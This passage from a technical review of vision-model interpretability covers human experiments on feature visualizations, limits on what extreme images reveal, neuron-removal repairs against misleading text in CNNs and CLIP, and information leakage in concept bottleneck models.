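Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which that mistake should matter. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. If the neuron detects eyes, covering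 the eyes should lower its activation more than covering the rest of the face.

The study recruited 323 crowdworkers, and its two first authors also took part as experts. It tested 18 InceptionV1 neurons from nine layers under five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each. One group saw nine synthetic images for each neuron, one saw nine photographs, and one saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw photographs that were blurred except for the most important patch, and the last group saw no reference images.

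Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time. They can beat guessing because a patch over the main object usually matters more than a patch over the sky. Someone who knew nothing about the neuron could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy with the main object visible. With synthetic images, accuracy rose to 67% (68% in the paper's abstract), and the other three kinds of picture gave 66% to 67%. Experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than crowdworkers, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

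Accuracy varied widely between neurons, which the averages don't show. People did very well on a few, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black. On most neurons they did about as well as guessing or slightly better, and on one in an early layer they did clearly worse than guessing. People also tended to be more accurate when the two patches differed more in their effect.

A square patch can't cover an irregular object precisely, so a more careful edit might have been easier to predict. But this would apply equally to all five conditions, so the result is still good evidence that synthetic images have no special advantage in revealing causes, at least for this method and this network.

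### Newer and larger networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later returned to the easier task of choosing between two photographs in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 neurons from nine networks, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks. For every network, people chose correctly about 80% of the time when the neuron's preferred inputs were shown as photographs, and less often when they were shown as synthetic images. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

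Accuracy fell sharply when the test became slightly harder. For two networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Even this first step lowered accuracy considerably when the reference images were photographs, and brought it close to chance when they were synthetic.

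Rare concepts may explain part of this drop. An ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, so even if all of its images activate a neuron more than any others, they make up only a tenth of the top 1%. The other nine tenths must activate the neuron for some other reason, which the nine strongest images may not show. Zimmermann and colleagues considered the objection that the harder photographs might involve a separate kind of behaviour, but they found that the distribution of activations tapers off smoothly, with no separate peaks. A smooth distribution can still contain images that activate the neuron for different reasons.

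*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people, so that far more neurons could be tested. The method compares both test photographs with the strongly and weakly activating references and estimates how likely a person is to choose correctly. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual neurons. The researchers also used the scores to pick neurons that should be especially easy or hard for people, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

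They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have less predictable neurons, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from a group of very unpredictable neurons that some networks largely lack.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

People can choose the right photograph without knowing what the neuron detects. For example, if all the weakly activating references show monkeys and one of the two test photographs shows a monkey, the other is probably correct. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by taking both sets of references from the same or similar categories. In three experiments with 481 participants, they compared neurons with directions learned from the same layers. With the control in place, participants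 were right 76.2% of the time for neurons in a ResNet50 and 85.1% for directions. In VGG16, they were right 77.1% of the time for neurons and 81.5% for directions. When the researchers inspected the control, it seemed to have only partly worked.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the shortcut by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the neuron prefers. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 comparison, people had scored 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. The automated scores for 835 networks use the same kind of comparison,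 so small differences between networks in that ranking may also come from the shortcut.

The 2026 study therefore used tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs, and maps showing where activation was high in each photograph. They then either clicked where they expected high activation in a new photograph or described what the pictures had in common. The 377 participants who passed the checks worked with directions found by sparse autoencoders, rather than single neurons, in six vision transformers. Two had learned from class labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images without class labels and serve as the basis for many applications.

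In the clicking task, a click on the strongest point of the map scores 100, and a click on a point of average strength scores 50. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction are. Confidence ranges from 1 to 5.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
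| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement, so people's confidence that they understand the pictures is weak evidence that they do.

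Networks whose directions respond to small, well-defined regions did best. The scoring doesn't explain this, because a random click scores less on average when the activation is concentrated in a small area. If the average strength is higher than the strength in 80% of the map, for example, a random click scores only about 35. But a comparison of six networks can't establish that concentrated activation caused the higher scores.

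### Does the network process both kinds of image alike?

A synthetic image may activate a neuron by a different route than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this in an unmodified InceptionV1. They used the neurons of the last layer, each of which stands for one class, so there is no doubt about what the neuron should detect. For every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three pairs of images:

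- two photographs of the same class (s_same)
- photographs of two different classes (s_diff)
- a photograph of a class and the synthetic image for that class (s_vis).

They then put the last similarity on a scale set by the other two:

normalised similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means the synthetic image of a cat resembles cat photographs as closely as those photographs resemble each other. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than an airplane photograph does. The value was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

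Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images, which is somewhat stronger than their result supports. Airplane photographs resemble each other partly because most of them contain sky. A synthetic image that showed only what the airplane neuron responds to would leave out the sky, which would make it less similar to the photographs. But it should still show wings, and this network's middle layers respond to parts of objects. A similarity near 0 in those layers is hard to explain if the synthetic image contains the same parts as the photographs.

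### What the strongest and weakest images cannot settle

The same paper has a theorem on when a visualization is guaranteed to be reliable. The theorem treats a neuron as a function f that turns an image, given as *d* numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes a perfect visualization, which supplies the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values, f_max and f_min. The user may apply any rule to turn this information into predictions for other images.

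Without knowing anything else about the neuron, a user can always predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max and never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if the user knows that f is a trained neural network. Whatever rule the user chooses, for every neuron there is another possible neuron with exactly the same visualization on which the rule is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 for some image.

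Two neurons with identical visualizations can respond very differently to the same image. Suppose an image has a single pixel *x*, and two neurons both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, with activation always rising in between. The first rises slowly to 0.01 at x = 0.99 and then shoots up. The second shoots up to 0.99 at x = 0.01 and then rises slowly. Their visualizations are identical, but at x = 0.5 the first outputs about 0.005 and the second about 0.995. Any prediction for x = 0.5 based on the visualizations must be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

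The paper goes through several assumptions about the neuron and asks what each would guarantee.

| What the user knows about f | Can predict the activation, at least roughly | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | no | no |
| It consists of straight pieces, always rises, or is convex | no | no |
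| It changes no faster than a known limit | no | only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | no | no |
| It is a straight line in one input | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible images, including ones that look like static, so it is compatible with the 82% accuracy that people reached on ordinary photographs using synthetic images. But it does mean that researchers can establish such accuracy only by testing, and have to test again for each new kind of network or photograph. Real photographs that strongly activate a neuron have the same limitation as synthetic images, because they also show its behaviour only at the extreme.

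Geirhos and colleagues also demonstrated that someone with access to a network can deliberately alter its visualizations while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization never claimed that it was enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". On this view, researchers use the images to guess what a neuron detects, then test the guess with other methods. Olah and colleagues worked this way in 2020, when only one of their seven arguments about curve neurons came from visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and advise combining them with photographs and other methods.

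Synthetic images can be useful for exploration even if they are a poor guide on average. As with neuron 55, a varied set of them may reveal a second concept that is missing from the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, and a researcher can then test the neuron on photographs of that concept. The human experiments did not measure this benefit, because they scored predictions and not the discovery of new hypotheses. Their results are still a reason to look at the photographs first, and to treat a hypothesis drawn from either kind of picture as untested.

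### Predicting the neuron is not predicting the decision

All these tasks test how well people can predict activations. In the zebra example, someone could learn to predict neuron A's activation perfectly and still know nothing about the zebra score. Colin and colleagues recognised this gap in their 2024 study and separately estimated how sensitive the class scores were to each neuron and direction. In ResNet50, neurons and directions had about the same influence on the scores, although people found the directions easier to predict.

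Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training. Their automated interpretability score was already above chance before training began, when the network could not yet classify anything. The score peaked at about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined while the classifier became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, for example for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

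The two kinds of prediction are most similar in the output layer, where a neuron's activation is the score of a class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covered-patch task for output neurons of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Both the network and the type of visualization significantly affected how often the 174 participants chose correctly. Someone who succeeds at this task can predict which part of a photograph supports a class score. But the classifier's answer also depends on the scores of all the other classes, and the task doesn't show which concept neurons inside the network produced any of these scores.

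## Repairing classifiers through concept neurons, and building classifiers from them

Someone who knows what a neuron detects and how the classifier uses it should be able to predict which mistakes removing the neuron will fix. A repair that works as predicted is therefore evidence that the neuron detects the concept it is labeled with and that the classifier relies on it. Researchers have tried such repairs on trained networks, mostly to stop them from relying on misleading cues. Others skip the search for concept neurons and train networks whose units are assigned concepts from the start.

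### Removing text neurons

Text in a photograph can mislead a classifier, so that an apple with the word "iPod" on it is classified as an iPod. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced the labelling method MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) built a classifier with this weakness and tried to repair it. They trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, and added the correct class name to the top-left corner of half the images. They then tested it on images with a randomly chosen class name added, usually the wrong one. The network classified 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text.

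The repair had three steps:

1. MILAN described 1,024 of the network's neurons, and the researchers selected the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".
2. They removed each of these neurons on its own and measured the loss of accuracy on held-out images like those used in training.
3. They then removed the neurons cumulatively, starting with the one whose removal had cost the least.

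Removing 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, which closed 44% of the gap. As a control, Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the neurons in the same way, regardless of label, and removed them in that order, which raised accuracy by less than one point. This control is more informative than removing neurons at random because it rules out the possibility that accuracy improves whenever unneeded neurons are removed.

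However, they chose the number 13 by looking at accuracy on the misleading images, which someone repairing a real classifier may not have. Using only the held-out images, they would have stopped at 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points. The ranking may also have limited the repair. Half of the held-out images carried correct text, so removing a neuron that the network relied on heavily to read text would have lowered accuracy and put that neuron near the end of the list.

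The result supports the labels of the removed neurons as a group, but not each label individually. A neuron that responded to any sharp marks in the corner could also have been labelled "text", and removing it would have helped just as much.

The same paper reports using a neuron's label to cause a classification error. The label mentioned both animals and vehicles, and the neuron strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier's output was "amphibian", which they took to mean an animal. But ImageNet's "amphibian" class consists of amphibious vehicles, so the output was a reasonable description of the pasted object. The result is therefore weak evidence for the label, because a successful prediction is good evidence only if it would be surprising without the label.

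### The same repair in CLIP

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) made a similar repair to several sizes of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with phrases, but they removed attention heads instead of neurons. They measured how much each head attended to the part of an image where they had added text. Starting with the head that attended to it most, they removed each head if doing so improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point.

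Hufe and colleagues had to remove at most 10.1% of the attention heads. Accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet classes rose by up to 22 points when the images contained misleading text, and fell by less than one point when they contained no text. They also varied the heads' attention gradually, and the text influenced the answer less as the share of attention going to the image shrank. This graded effect is better evidence of the heads' role than removal alone.

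After the repair, one of the five models scored 1.74 points lower at recognising types of aircraft and 1.17 points lower at recognising food. The repair is also meant to make the models worse at reading, so Hufe and colleagues recommend the repaired models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the benefit of recognising text.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed text-related units of a sparse autoencoder instead. The table compares this with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to CLIP's text input and does not look for text units.

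| Defence | Accuracy on RTA-100 | Accuracy on PAINT | Accuracy on Materzyńska's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Suppressing text units | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Defense-Prefix did about as well as suppressing the text units on two of the collections and better on the third, so a repair can succeed without anyone knowing which units carry the cue. Suppressing the text units reveals more about the network but is not clearly a better defence.

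### Repairs that reveal little about concepts

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, select neurons by the mistakes that accompany their activity. For each neuron and class, they calculate

δ = median activation on misclassified images of the class − median activation on correctly classified ones.

If δ is positive, the method sets the neuron to zero and retrains the last layer. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them will misclassify many waterbirds photographed on land. A neuron that responds to land will be more active on those mistakes than on the correct answers.

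The method needs no concept labels. Zheng and colleagues consider neurons for irrelevant features inherently difficult to separate from neurons for essential ones, because networks mix the two. They expect average accuracy to fall slightly, since the repaired classifier may do worse on waterbirds on water, but they expect accuracy to improve on the group the original classifier got wrong most often.

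They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that the method brings the classifier closer to an unbiased one. In the proof, the weight on the misleading cue does not change, and the improvement comes entirely from a better weight on the essential features. A repaired classifier can therefore make fewer mistakes while depending on the cue as much as before, so a lower error rate alone does not show that the repair removed the cue's influence.

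Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) did use labels to guide the repair in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*. They used ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, to list the essential concepts of each scene, such as a bed for "bedroom". They then disabled 20 neurons that mostly matched other concepts. This raised a ResNet18's accuracy by only about 1.3%, while disabling neurons that matched essential concepts lowered it by much more. Disabling a neuron can remove a bad reason for an answer but can't add a good one, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely corrects a wrong prediction on its own.

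Retraining the network to recognise the essential concepts as well as the scenes gained 3.27%. The improvement of over 26% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different experiment. In that experiment, a separate classifier that received both explanation scores and the network's activations raised accuracy from 53.0% to 67.1%, a relative gain of 26.7%.

### A layer with nothing but concept units

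In a finished network, researchers have to show by experiment that a decision depends on a particular neuron, and can rarely show that it depends on nothing else. A concept bottleneck model settles the second point by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit for each of *k* chosen concepts. They trained each unit to predict its concept, and computed the output from these units alone:

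output = g(a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₖ(x))

The first stage turns the image *x* into the activations a₁(x) to aₖ(x), and the second stage, g, turns these into class scores. In an ordinary network, g would also receive r(x), the activations of the layer's other neurons, but this layer has no other neurons.

Two images that produce the same *k* activations are guaranteed to get the same output, because g receives the same input for both. No experiment is needed to establish this. A difference between two images can affect the decision only by changing a concept unit's activation. If g is a weighted sum, each unit's contribution to a class score is also known exactly.

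The design lets users intervene. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur on an X-ray is only an artefact can correct the bone-spur unit, and the model then recomputes its estimate of the arthritis's severity.

The guarantee does not cover everything an explanation needs. A unit could have a weight of 0, like neuron A in the zebra example, although anyone can check this by looking at g. More seriously, the structure does not ensure that a unit detects the concept it is named after. For example, the attribute labels in Koh and colleagues' bird data were noisy, so the researchers used a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having black wings, even in a photograph that hid them. A "black wings" unit can then score well by recognising a crow from its beak.

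*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a unit. It found that a unit can predict its concept accurately even when it relies on features that aren't specific to that concept.

### A stripe unit that tells zebras from tigers

A concept unit can also be accurate and still carry extra information about the class, which researchers call leakage. This is possible because most bottleneck models use soft scores, such as 0.75, instead of a plain yes or no.

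Suppose a made-up bottleneck has a single unit, "stripes", and must distinguish horses, zebras and tigers. The true concept can't separate zebras from tigers, since both have stripes. But training rewards correct classes as well as correct concepts, so the unit learns to give zebras a score of 0.75 and tigers a score of 0.95. If *a* is the unit's activation, the second stage computes

horse score = 0
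zebra score = 10a − 4
tiger score = 30a − 21.

| Animal | Stripes | Unit's activation | Answer | Answer if a user sets the unit to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 0.05 | horse | horse |
| Zebra | 1 | 0.75 | zebra | tiger |
| Tiger | 1 | 0.95 | tiger | tiger |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit detects stripes perfectly. The decision depends only on this unit, and setting it to zero turns every answer into "horse". Yet "it is a zebra because it has stripes" is a poor explanation, because the answer depends on *how far* the activation is above 0.5, which has nothing to do with whether there are stripes. In the last column, a user confirms that the zebra has stripes by raising the score from 0.75 to 1, and this changes a correct answer into a wrong one.

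*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could matter in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may encode that information in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

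### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For a unit with activation aᵢ, its true concept cᵢ and the class y, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(aᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the class. With three equally common animals, H(y) is 1.58 bits. Knowing whether there are stripes reveals 0.92 bits, but the unit's activation reveals all 1.58, so the leakage is (1.58 − 0.92)/1.58 ≈ 0.42. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more two units reveal about each other than their true concepts do.

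Measuring accuracy does not detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted all concepts and classes with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the units' activations with the true concept values and compared each model with a second stage trained on those values from the start. One model matched that second stage's accuracy, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Training differed only in the weight given to predicting the concepts, which was a tenth as large for the model that did worse.

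Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL scores and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, so the score is a rather imprecise guide in at least one medical setting.

Giving too little weight to the concepts is one cause of leakage. Another is an incomplete list of concepts, as in the zebra example. Incomplete lists increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also grew in 7 of 9 comparisons when the second stage was a weighted sum but the task required something more complicated. Designers often choose a weighted sum because it is easy to read. But if it is too simple for the task, training can push the missing complexity into the units, and the weights then apply to units that no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

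A near-zero leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run of each:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The last design has clean concept units, but it scores well because it predicts the class from the image instead of from those units. So a low score is reassuring only if the model predicts the class from its concepts alone.

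Some tests compare performance instead of estimating information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least correlated with the class and checks whether their units predict the class better than the true values do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the class, so if the model still classifies well, its units must be carrying class information that did not come from the labels.

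### Preventing leakage or living with it

The surest remedy is to train the second stage on true yes-or-no values and round the units' scores before passing them to it. This "hard" bottleneck can't leak information through the size of its scores. In the zebra example, rounding would reduce accuracy from 100% to 67%, because zebras and tigers would look the same. Adding a unit for hooves would restore the accuracy but would require more labelling.

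Putting more weight on the concepts during training is less reliable. Parisini and colleagues found that it reduces leakage but never eliminates it, and that too much weight makes the model worse at its task. The latent-class model instead represents how concepts depend on one another. It showed no sign of leakage in its creators' tests, including the shuffling test.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that eliminating leakage is often the wrong goal, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage has to ignore useful information. He compared two models on the bird data, using only 22 of the 112 attributes. One was a strict bottleneck. The other had 500 additional unnamed units, and its training penalised errors made when all the concept units were set to their true values, so that it would respond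 properly to corrections.

The leaky model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly and the strict one 47.6%, though their concept predictions were almost equally good (AUROC 0.937 and 0.939). The leaky model also benefited more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict models trained separately shared 4.5. A leaky model trained without the special penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

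These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model's concepts can explain its decisions. Even if five named units have large weights, 500 small weights could together matter more, and the 25.7-point difference in accuracy shows that information beyond the 22 concepts often determines the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model would be far less accurate without explaining any more.

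Parisini and colleagues conclude the opposite for high-risk uses. They consider a task unsuitable for this approach if the available concepts aren't sufficient and no more can be added. Their main example is the concept embedding model, which gives the second stage a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score. On the bird data, these models were about as accurate with up to 90% of the concepts removed as with all of them, so the few remaining named concepts could hardly account for what the models had learned.

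The leaky model seems the better choice for someone who wants a bird identified and can check the answer. An auditor can't rely on it to show that a decision did not depend on something unnamed.

### Designated units without a strict bottleneck

Other designs assign concepts to parts of a network without training each unit to output a concept score. In *TCNL*, Wang and Zhu (2022) asked 79 people which concepts matter for recognising mammals, and chose the head, torso, legs and overall shape. They gave each concept its own group of layers and trained each group so that another network could draw the corresponding part of the animal from the group's activations. The classifier used the combined output of all four groups.

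Wang and Zhu counted a neuron as related to a concept if removing the concept from the image lowered the neuron's activation by more than the average for its layer. In most comparisons, their networks had more of these neurons than ordinary networks did, but not for shelves and seats in a ResNet trained on scenes. Because the measure is relative, it is a poor guide to how strongly a layer responds. If every neuron in a layer lost the same amount of activation, none would count, however large the loss.

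The networks weighted the concepts differently from people. The head accounted for 44% of the importance in people's ratings but 22% in a VGG network, where shape mattered most (33%). Assigning concepts to parts of a network therefore does not determine how much each concept affects the decision.

Espinosa Zarlenga nearly reversed the usual procedure by making an otherwise ordinary network use 22 concept neurons before they could detect their concepts. He never trained these neurons to predict concepts, but set them to the true concept values during some of the training and penalised wrong classifications. As a result, the neurons came to detect their concepts moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

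### What it costs to choose the concepts in advance

Koh and colleagues' experiments give the clearest comparison with ordinary networks. After training the standard network in the table, they trained linear classifiers to read the concepts from its activations. The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors in the predicted grade of arthritis.

| Model | Bird species: errors | Bird attributes: errors | Knee X-rays: error in grade |
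|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |
| Bottleneck, stages trained independently | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, second stage trained after the first | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, stages trained together | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On birds, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Training both stages together recovered most of the loss, but it also permits leakage.

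The standard network identified birds best, but the attributes that birdwatchers use were harder to recover from its activations, as the second column shows. Labelling neurons after training can therefore miss these attributes, since even a careful search might not find neurons that match them well.

Bottlenecks also need far more annotation than labelling neurons after training, which can reuse one annotated collection, such as Broden, for many networks. Labelling 112 attributes in each of 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements, and labelling ten concepts in each of 36,369 X-rays takes about 364,000 judgements by radiologists. Labelling each species once would take only 22,400 judgements, but it makes it easier for a unit to recognise the crow instead of its wings. On X-rays, bottlenecks partly offset the extra annotation because they matched the standard network's accuracy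 with far fewer training images.

Label-free bottleneck models avoid most of this work. A language model typically proposes the concepts, and a model such as CLIP scores how well each one fits an image. These bottleneck models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and they depend on CLIP recognising the concepts, which is doubtful in specialised fields. They also pass continuous scores to the second stage, and in the tests in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a label-free model leaked strongly because its second stage predicted the class from those scores.
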